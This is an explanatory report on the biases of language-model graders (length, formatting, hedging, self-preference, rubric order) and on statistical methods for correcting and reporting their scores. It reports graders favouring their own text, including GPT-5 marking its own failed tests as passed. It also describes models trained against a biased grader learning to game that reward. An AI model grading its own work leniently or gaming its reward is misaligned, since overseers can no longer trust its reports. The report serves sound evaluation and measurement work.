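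The evidence is therefore mixed, although *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several earlier studies also found graders avoiding the ends of the scale. Adding the same correction to every score can't remove this compression. Compression of an aspect's scores also reduces that aspect's effective weight. In the earlier example with uncorrelated scores, halving the spread of the readability scores would cut readability's share of the variance between totals from 38% to 13%.

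*Bunching* means using only a few of the available scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that graders' scores for chatbot answers crowded near the top of the scale. It suggests that most answers seem good when a grader has nothing to compare them to. Graders were harsh toward student essays, so whether they are harsh or generous may depend on the kind of text.

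Bunching hurts most on aspects where nearly every text gets the same score. In the earlier study of creativity, for example, one model gave every AI-written story a 5 on six aspects. Expected scores, or averages of several runs at a temperature above 0, recover some of the differences between texts that single scores lose. In tests of *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining graders' outputs, the average rank correlation was 0.26 with single scores, 0.31 with expected scores and 0.37 with both. Neither expected scores nor averages help if the grader puts nearly all the probability on a 4 for every report.

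### Length

Length bias is a preference for longer text even when it is no better. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes early evidence that GPT-4 favored longer answers over shorter ones of similar quality, and sometimes preferred a long answer that was wrong. One explanation is that longer answers usually contain more information, so length is a useful clue to quality except when the extra words add no content.

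*Judging the Judges* tested this with 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long on average but with no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one:

| Grader | Preference for padded answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
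| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

The two negative values come from net differences of only six and two pairs, so they are weak evidence that any grader prefers short answers. All five graders favored longer answers when the extra length was useful, choosing a complete answer over the same answer with its end cut off at least 88% of the time.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 graders. Its measure of the bias was below 0.011 for every grader on MT-Bench's chatbot answers, but the study warns against assuming the same for other rubrics and tasks. The two results are compatible. Real chatbot answers usually differ in quality as well as length, and a grader may rely on length mainly when it finds few other differences between them.

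In the running example, descriptiveness is probably the score that padding can inflate most easily, because padding can look like detail. If padding raised that score by half a point, the total would rise by 0.2, enough to break the tie between X and Y. A rubric that lists the facts a full description must contain would make padding less likely to raise the score.

### Formatting and confident wording

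*Judging the Judges* found a larger bias toward formatting. It compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. On the same kind of scale, the preference for Markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. If there are no ties, a score of 0.76 means the grader chose the formatted version 88% of the time.

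Some preference for formatting is reasonable, since it can make a text easier to read. But two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average, while every grader except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Asking the graders to reason step by step before choosing reduced the bias to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, which are both still strong preferences.

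The organization could remove the formatting before it grades descriptiveness and actionability but keep it when it grades readability, because layout is part of readability. This would require at least two calls per report.

Confident wording also raises scores. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write two new versions of each of 504 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with instructions to keep the scientific content the same. One version sounded more certain, and the other contained many more *hedges*, phrases such as "it appears that". Six graders read each version separately and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10.

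| Grader | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores (confident, hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average difference of 0.4 between the confident and hedged versions of a paper is slightly smaller than the standard deviation between runs, 0.49, so it would be hard to notice in a single pair of scores. Averaging ten runs would reduce the random error to about 0.15 but leave the bias unchanged. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, this grader accepted the confident version and rejected the hedged one for 21% of the papers, and did the reverse for 3%.

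The effect is mostly a penalty for hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six graders scored the hedged versions lower than the originals, but only two clearly scored the confident versions higher than the originals. In a further test, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three graders tested, while removing words that stress certainty had a smaller effect.

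Some of the penalty may be deserved, since "the method may improve accuracy" is a weaker claim than "the method improves accuracy", even when the data are the same. Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked that the rewriting had preserved the content. Their factual consistency score was lowest for the hedged versions, at 0.90 out of 1, and rose to 0.94 when they removed the hedges, so the hedges caused part of the difference.

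In their written reviews, the graders commented more favorably on the confident versions, especially on their presentation but also on their method and contribution, which the rewriting was not supposed to change. In the running example, a writer who honestly reports that the feed belt "probably" slipped could score lower on descriptiveness than one who states that it did.

Rewriting the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers, without adding mistakes, made no clear difference to the scores.

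Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested two remedies for biases like these. The first adds a warning about a particular bias to the prompt. The second has the grader choose an answer, examine its own choice for signs of that bias, and then decide again. The graders compared a right answer with a wrong one that had a misleading advantage. The table shows how often the strongest and the smallest of the three graders chose the right answer:

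| Advantage of the wrong answer | Grader | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | After self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Longer | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Better formatted | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Better formatted | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| More confident | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
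| More confident | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Invented citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Self-criticism did better than the ordinary prompt in 20 of 21 combinations of grader and bias. The warning helped mainly with confident wording and invented citations, and for citations it worked better than self-criticism. Graders often labeled a citation as fake afterward but still rated their choice as unbiased.

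Formatting rarely led Claude Opus 4.6 to choose a wrong answer, although *Judging the Judges* found strong preferences for formatting in other graders. This is probably because a clear difference in correctness outweighs style, whereas style is the only difference between two texts with the same content. The remedies may therefore help less with scores for readability or actionability, where no answer is simply wrong. Yin and colleagues did not test such aspects.

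### Text from the grader's own model family

Graders also tend to favor text that they or closely related models wrote. They may recognize their own style, or favor any text that is predictable to them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that the bias was related more to how well a model could identify its own text and to the length of its answers than to predictability.

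In one study, 12 models answered HealthBench's medical questions and graded one another's answers with its yes-or-no criteria. To measure each grader's preference for its own answers, the study compared its scores with a panel's and subtracted the grader's general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points too many on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B about 11. The two Llama models showed no preference for their own answers. The panel included models related to many of the graders, so it probably shared some of their preferences, which would make these estimates too low.

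Precise criteria did not remove the bias. In a coding experiment, GPT-5 judged whether programs had passed specific tests, which a computer can check. It was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. The failures in its own programs may also have been harder to spot, but when Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of four groups.

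On HealthBench, the bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that subtract points. In the running example, readability is the closest match to communication, so a report written with the grader's own model might gain most on readability. This is consistent with the earlier finding that GPT-4's fluency scores tracked how predictable a text was.

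A majority vote of five graders from different model families reduced the bias on a test of instruction following but did not eliminate it. Leaving out criteria on which graders disagreed also helped, but this changes what the total score measures. A simpler precaution is to choose a grader from a different family than the models that wrote the texts.

### The order and wording of the rubric

A model choosing one of five described score levels may favor a level because of its place in the list, as it might with the options in a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with ten orders of the levels, chosen so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A grader without this bias would choose each position 20% of the time.

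On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first more often, 28% to 17%, and GPT-OSS-120B chose each close to 20% of the time. If a rubric lists its levels from 1 to 5, as is usual, a preference for the last position raises scores.

When one call grades several aspects, their order also affects the scores. Moving an aspect within the list changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 5-point scale for most graders, and by 0.8 at most. A change of 0.8 in actionability would move the weighted total by 0.32.

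Repeating the same prompt did little to help. Xu and colleagues measured how much the correlation with human scores improved when they averaged over all ten orders of the score levels, compared with one run in a fixed order. Averaging over three different orders gave 70% of that improvement and five gave 87%, but averaging ten runs in the same order gave only 8%. These runs were at temperature 0, where repeated answers are nearly identical, so ten runs at a higher temperature might improve the correlation more. A higher temperature would not remove the preference for certain positions, though, which was about equally strong at every temperature from 0 to 1.

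Telling the model to ignore the order had almost no effect, and adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the bias by about a third. Shuffling the rubric at random worked about as well as using balanced orders. The organization can therefore shuffle the levels and aspects for each of its planned runs without adding more.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines two other parts of the prompt that might affect scores: the labels for the score levels, such as letters or Roman numerals instead of digits, and the score attached to a reference answer. It makes sense to keep both the same when comparing scores over time.

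The wording of a criterion might also influence the verdict regardless of the text. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a grader's yes-or-no verdicts from the criteria alone. The classifier predicted them better than chance on medical conversations and research questions.

This result alone doesn't show a bias, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Few answers will give the exact dose of a drug, so a classifier will usually be right to predict "no" for a criterion that requires one. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on the medical conversations. In one, they kept the criterion and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 38% of 493 pairs. In the other, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion.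 The verdict changed in 17% of cases for one model's answers and 32% for another's.

The grader was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so these figures are less alarming than they would be for a current grader. Another small model wrote the test answers and the reversed criteria, and may have made mistakes that the researchers' checks missed. Some verdicts also should not have changed. For example, an answer that never mentions surgery fails both "recommends surgery" and "advises against surgery". The tests are still easy to repeat. The organization could delete every deadline from a few reports and check whether the verdicts on deadlines change.

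### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

Averaging several graders reduces steady errors that differ between them, such as one grader's severity or its preference for its own text. It can't reduce an error that they all make. If the errors of $M$ graders are equally large and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, the panel is only as good as

$$M_{\text{effective}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

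graders with independent errors.

| Correlation between errors | 3 graders | 10 graders | Unlimited graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |

Rao and Callison-Burch found strong evidence of shared errors. They compared their three language model graders with Jev, a classifier that gives each permitted answer a probability and writes no text. Because Jev works differently, they expected it to make different mistakes. They took its 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of texts, 84 in all. The language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 96.0% of them repeated Jev's wrong answer.

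If the errors were independent, the figure would have been 50.3%. This baseline is high because it already accounts for shared severity. It is calculated from how often each grader gives the same wrong answer to other texts with the same criterion and human score.

Some of these errors may be problems with the human scores. For the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed in 62 of the 72 cases. The pattern is weaker but still present across all of Jev's errors, not just the most confident ones. The language models repeated Jev's answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six of the seven sets, and 9 points more often on the learner essays.

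More expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of the confident errors. A second classifier, built by a different company, shared 86.5% of its confident errors with the language models, which is lower but still above the expected 47.9%. When Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of several graders, it was never clearly more accurate than the best grader alone.

This limits what the earlier results on panels can show. In the essay study, three graders had a much higher dependability coefficient than three runs of one grader, but that coefficient counts only disagreement as error. If all three graders overrate padded reports, their agreement will raise the coefficient.

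Adding a fourth model is unlikely to fix a shared error that comes from the rubric. For example, if people accept a job title as the "owner" of an action but the rubric doesn't mention this, every model may accept only a name. Adding a sentence to the rubric saying that job titles count could correct all of them.

### Training against a biased grader

Consistent grading errors do more harm when a developer uses the grades as rewards in training. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. Random errors favor different answers each time and largely cancel over many examples. But if the grader consistently gives extra credit for headings or confident wording, the model learns to use them. Averaging several runs for each answer reduces the noise in the reward, which can make such a bias easier to learn along with the qualities the developer wants.

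The clearest evidence concerns length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes 2023 research in which reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, learned to score longer answers higher even when the extra text was no more helpful. Such rewards can lower the quality of answers, as in the earlier experiment, where checklists that mostly rewarded inclusion made answers more complete but worse overall.

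Self-preference could have a similar effect when a model trains on its own grades. Pombal and colleagues expect it to make progress stall sooner, but they did not test this. To check for such problems, a developer can have answers from before and after training compared by people or by a grader from another model family with a different rubric. If the training grader's scores keep rising while these comparisons show no improvement or a decline, the model is probably learning the grader's biases.

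## How can scores be checked, corrected and reported?

The organization needs scores from another source, usually people, to find the errors that repeated runs can't reveal. A modest number of human scores is enough to estimate how harsh the grader is and to correct averages and pass rates, but they can't make the grader better at telling good reports from bad ones.

### A human-scored sample

The organization could draw 60 reports at random and have two people score each one for descriptiveness, actionability and readability. Both should use the grader's rubric without seeing each other's scores or the grader's. If they scored only the reports whose grades looked odd, the grader would seem worse than it is.

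Each aspect needs its own comparison because errors can cancel in the total. If actionability has twice the weight of readability, a grader that scores actionability 0.3 points too low and readability 0.6 points too high still gets the average total right.

The two people will disagree, which limits how well any grader can do against their scores. If two people's scores have a correlation of $r$ and their errors are independent, even a perfect grader's scores would have a correlation of only

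$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

with the average of $k$ people's scores. When $r$ is 0.5, this limit is 0.71 with one person, 0.82 with two and 0.87 with three. A correlation of 0.65 with one person's scores would then be close to the best possible result.

On the four sets of English essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the best graders' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.69 with one trained person's scores. A second trained person's scores had correlations of only 0.62 to 0.77 with the first person's, so the graders came closer to human agreement than their correlations alone suggest.

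Human raters can disagree with each other more than language models do. On the SummEval summaries, Anand measured how much raters disagreed about which summarization systems were better, relative to the real differences between the systems. The figure was 0.07 to 0.13 for language models, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. One expert's scores are therefore an unreliable standard, and a second or third expert is worth paying for.

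Averaging doesn't help when people disagree about what an aspect means. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people agree or that a rule fixed in advance settles their disagreements. The organization would need such a rule before it treated the human scores as correct.

### Adding an offset or fitting a line

The simplest correction adds the average difference between the human scores $h$ and the grader's scores $x$ to every score:

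$$x' = x + (\bar{h} - \bar{x})$$

A line can also stretch or compress the scores:

$$x' = a + bx \qquad \text{with} \qquad b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}, \quad a = \bar{h} - b\bar{x}$$

Suppose people and the grader have both scored four reports for actionability. The average human score is 3.5 and the grader's is 3, so the offset is 0.5. The best-fitting line for predicting human scores from the grader's has a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −1.

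| Report | People | Grader | With offset | With line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Typical error | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The offset raises reports X and Y equally, so they stay tied. The line turns X's 3 for actionability into 3.5 and Y's 4 into 5, which puts Y ahead, 4.2 to 4.0. Four reports are far too few to justify a change like that. The line would also turn a 5 into 6.5, so the program would have to cap it at 5.

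Sunkavalli tested these corrections on the Portuguese essays. Each correction used a small set of human-scored essays and was tested on 400 others, and Sunkavalli repeated this with 200 random splits of the essays. The errors are averages over the graders, on the scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Correction | Human-scored essays used | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
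| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Line | 100 | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of human scores | 100 | 178 |

The uncorrected graders did worse than if they had given every essay the average human score. That would have produced a typical error of about 180, the standard deviation of the human scores.

Ten essays were enough for most of the improvement because the error from estimating the offset shrinks quickly as essays are added. If the grader's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ after a perfect offset is applied, an offset estimated from $n$ texts leaves a typical error of $\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}$. With $\sigma$ at 159, this formula reproduces all three results for the offset. Even an unlimited number of essays would reduce the error only to 159.

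The line's result is also close to what the correlations predict. With a correlation of 0.52, the best possible line leaves an error of $180 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.52^2} = 154$. Reducing the error further would require a grader that ranks essays more as people do, or human scores with less random error. The line was not clearly better than the offset, because their ranges of results overlapped.

Corrected scores can still be too inaccurate for decisions about individual texts. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the harshest graders, wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with an offset based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, for a total of 26% misclassified. Correcting the scores with the line instead did no better. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the graders should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

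An offset also applies only to the rubric that produced it. When the graders gave the same essays one overall score instead of five aspect scores, their severity changed by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

### Checking the grader after an update

To detect the shifts in severity that model updates can cause, the organization can keep a fixed set of texts, score them before and after each update, and calculate the difference for each text. If the differences for $m$ texts have a mean of $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, the test statistic is

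$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{m}}$$

A value above about 2 or below about -2 suggests a real shift. Comparing each text with itself removes the differences in quality between texts, so the set can be small.

Sunkavalli simulated this check for the five model updates described earlier. With 20 essays, the check detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, and it raised a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing had changed. The smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays to detect. Watching for a change in agreement with human scores worked less well. With 20 essays, that method detected the 133-point drop between two Claude Sonnet versions 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether the new version was harsher or more lenient.

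Comparing the two versions requires no human scores. The organization needs them to find out which version's scores are closer to those people give, or to put both versions on the human scale. In Sunkavalli's simulation, a separate offset for each Sonnet version, based on 100 essays, reduced the false 133-point decline to nearly zero on average. In any single use, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points, or about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5.

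The organization should store the scores for its fixed set before it needs them, because the old model may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through Sunkavalli's study. Running the same check on a schedule would also catch changes that a provider doesn't announce.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose the organization wants to know what share of its reports give a deadline for every action. The grader marks 60% of 1,000 reports "yes". People then check 200 other reports, drawn at random, and find that 100 give a deadline for every action and 100 do not. The grader wrongly marks 30 of the 100 incomplete reports "yes", a *false-accept rate* of 0.30, and wrongly marks 10 of the 100 complete reports "no", a *false-reject rate* of 0.10.

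If the true share is $\theta$, the grader's "yes" answers come from correct reports that it accepts and faulty ones that it accepts by mistake:

$$p = \theta(1 - \text{FR}) + (1 - \theta)\,\text{FA}$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

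$$\theta = \frac{p - \text{FA}}{1 - \text{FA} - \text{FR}} = \frac{0.60 - 0.30}{1 - 0.30 - 0.10} = 0.50$$

Only half of the reports have all their deadlines. With these error rates, the grader's raw figure is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also understates real changes. If the true share rose from 50% to 70%, the grader's figure would rise by only 12 points, from 60% to 72%.

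The uncertainty comes from both sets of reports. For $n$ graded reports, $m_0$ checked reports without all their deadlines and $m_1$ with them, the approximate variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{\text{FA}(1-\text{FA})}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{\text{FR}(1-\text{FR})}{m_1}}{(1-\text{FA}-\text{FR})^2}$$

This gives a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. Three-quarters of the variance comes from the 200 checked reports, so grading more reports would barely narrow the interval. An interval calculated from the grader's answers alone would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the true share.

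The same method extends to scores from 1 to 5, with a table in place of the two error rates. The table shows how often the grader gives each score to texts with each human score. It has 25 entries and requires enough checked texts at every level. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated 1,000 paper reviews on a six-level scale with a grader that favored middle scores. The grader rated 312 papers "weak accept" when 250 belonged there, and a correction based on 200 checked papers reduced the count to 265.

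### Combining many model scores with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human scores instead of the error rates. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labeled sample with predictions on a large unlabeled one, and traces it to work by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. In its plain form, it takes the grader's average on the large set and subtracts the grader's average error on the human-scored sample:

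$$\hat\theta = \bar{x}_{\text{large}} - (\bar{x}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sample}})$$

For the deadlines, this gives 60% − (60% − 50%) = 50%. The method applies the same offset as before to an average, but it also supplies a valid confidence interval. It works for scores from 1 to 5 as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, also describe a tuned version called PPI++:

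$$\hat\theta = \bar{h}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\bar{x}_{\text{large}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sample}})$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the plain form, and setting it to 0 uses only the human scores. The best $\lambda$ is lower when the grader's scores are less closely related to people's, so a poor grader does little harm.

All the methods estimate 50% for the deadline example, but their precision differs:

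| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| False-accept and false-reject correction | 50% ± 10 points |
| Human verdicts on the 200 reports, without the grader | 50% ± 7 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 50% ± 7 points |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | 50% ± 6 points |

The grader's 1,000 extra verdicts add very little here. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the error-rate correction in large samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be less precise than using the human verdicts alone. Even in the most favorable case, when half of the texts pass, the grader must be right about 85% of the time on both good and bad texts for their correction to be more precise than the human verdicts alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough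 on an easier benchmark.

A better grader can save people a lot of work. Suppose the organization wants the average actionability score of 1,000 reports, and people score 50 of them. Suppose also that the standard deviation is 1 for the human scores and 0.8 for the grader's scores. The table shows how many human scores would be needed to get the same precision without the grader.

| Correlation between grader and people | Plain method | PPI++ |
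|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 90 | 94 |
| 0.3 | 42 | 55 |

With the weaker grader, the plain method is worse than discarding the grader and averaging the 50 human scores.

The error-rate correction has an advantage when the human sample is old. Suppose the organization reuses last year's 200 checked reports, but the true share of reports with deadlines has risen to 70% and the grader now marks 72% of reports as having them. The error-rate correction gives (0.72 − 0.30)/0.60 = 70%, the true share. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts last year's error of 10 points and gives 62%.

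That advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, and they can differ sharply between sets of texts. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Correcting both with a single set of error rates made Gemma look 33 points worse, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++, using separate samples for each model, correctly ranked Gemma higher but estimated its lead at 15 points.

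The cause was the denominator, 1 − FA − FR, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the denominator for each group of texts before using the same correction for all of them, and making weaker claims when the denominator is low. If the organization measured error rates on one department's reports and applied them to another's, it could rank the departments in the wrong order.

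All of these methods correct a rate or an average for a whole set, but they don't show which of the 1,000 reports the grader judged wrongly.

### Statistics that describe the texts

Some reliability statistics need only one run and no human scores, which makes them tempting. An *internal-consistency* coefficient measures whether the criteria on a checklist rise and fall together across texts. For $K$ criteria with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is approximately

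$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1 + (K-1)\bar\rho}$$

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) showed that such a coefficient can carry almost no information about the grader. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each from a random selection of ten facts, so the correct verdict on every fact was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which facts each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, the coefficient was 0.522 for the grader's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

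A flawless grader would also have scored 0.522, so the low value is not evidence of poor grading. It is low because Zhu chose the facts at random, so an answer with one fact was only slightly more likely to contain another. The average correlation between facts was 0.098, which the formula converts to 0.52.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. The grader's errors would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47 if they had been independent, but they clustered in certain answers, which raised the coefficient again. In simulations with the same overall error rate of 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the texts differed in quality.

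Error rates against the correct verdicts were far more useful. The grader was lenient, accepting 10.4% of the facts that were missing and rejecting only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so those are the lines to rewrite first. When no correct verdicts are available, Zhu suggests rewording the instructions several times and measuring how much the scores change, although this doesn't show whether any of the scores are right.

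### What published studies leave out

Readers can often not check such things because studies don't report them. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, took a random sample of 320, and found 227 that used a grader to compare AI systems. A language model recorded what each of these papers disclosed:

| Information | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Name of the grader | 91% |
| Number of test questions | 70% |
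| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Exact version of the grader | 39% |
| Control for the order of answers | 16% |
| Whether the evaluation was run more than once | 20% |

To check these figures, a person coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The person found that 17% of these papers stated whether the evaluation was repeated, and the model found 20%. The figures for uncertainty and exact version are less reliable, because the person counted more papers than the model did as reporting these details.

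The missing information matters because many reported improvements are small. Anand found 17 papers that claimed an improvement on MT-Bench. The median gain was 0.17 points on a 0-to-5 scale, and all 17 gains were below 0.54 points, the smallest difference Anand's own tests could detect with one grader and all 80 questions. Some of the gains may be real, but the scores alone are weak evidence for them.

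A reported interval may cover only part of the uncertainty. In two of Messing's applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out variation between graders and prompts. Intervals that included this variation would be two to three times as wide. A report should state which sources of variation its interval covers.

Reports should also include failed calls. At a pass mark of five facts, Zhu's grader made the right decision for 92.8% of the answers with usable verdicts. If the 30 answers without usable verdicts count as errors, the figure falls to 79.5%.

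### A completed report

With invented results, the organization's report could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Texts | 400 reports from 2026 |
| Grader | Model A, version of October 14, 2026, through its developer's own service, December 1–3 |
| Prompt | Rubric version 3, printed in full, with the score levels in a new random order for each run |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, with reasoning before the score |
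| Calls | One per aspect, three runs, 3,600 in total |
| Failed calls | 18, all successful on the second attempt |
| Weights | 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which managers chose before grading began |
| Spread between runs | Standard deviation of the total: 0.30 for one run, 0.17 for the average of three |
| Human sample | 60 random reports, which two people scored separately without seeing the grades |
| Correction | An offset for each aspect, which adds 0.30 to every total |
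| Average total | 3.24 before correction and 3.54 after, with a 95% interval of 3.4 to 3.7 |
| Covered by the interval | The choice of reports and the size of the human sample, but not other graders or prompts |

A second table compares the model's scores with those of two people. The last column shows the highest correlation that could be expected from a perfect grader, given how much the two people disagreed.

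| Aspect | Offset | Correlation between the two people | Correlation of grader with their average | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | +0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Actionability | +0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Readability | −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.79 |

Human disagreement can't explain the low correlation for readability, so the organization shouldn't use those scores alone to tell a writer that a report is hard to read. The offsets also show that the grader scores actionability too low.

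Before correction, report X averages 3.73 over the three runs and report Y averages 3.87. The difference of 0.14 is smaller than its standard error of 0.24, and correction doesn't change it because it adds the same offset to both averages. The organization should therefore report X and Y as tied.
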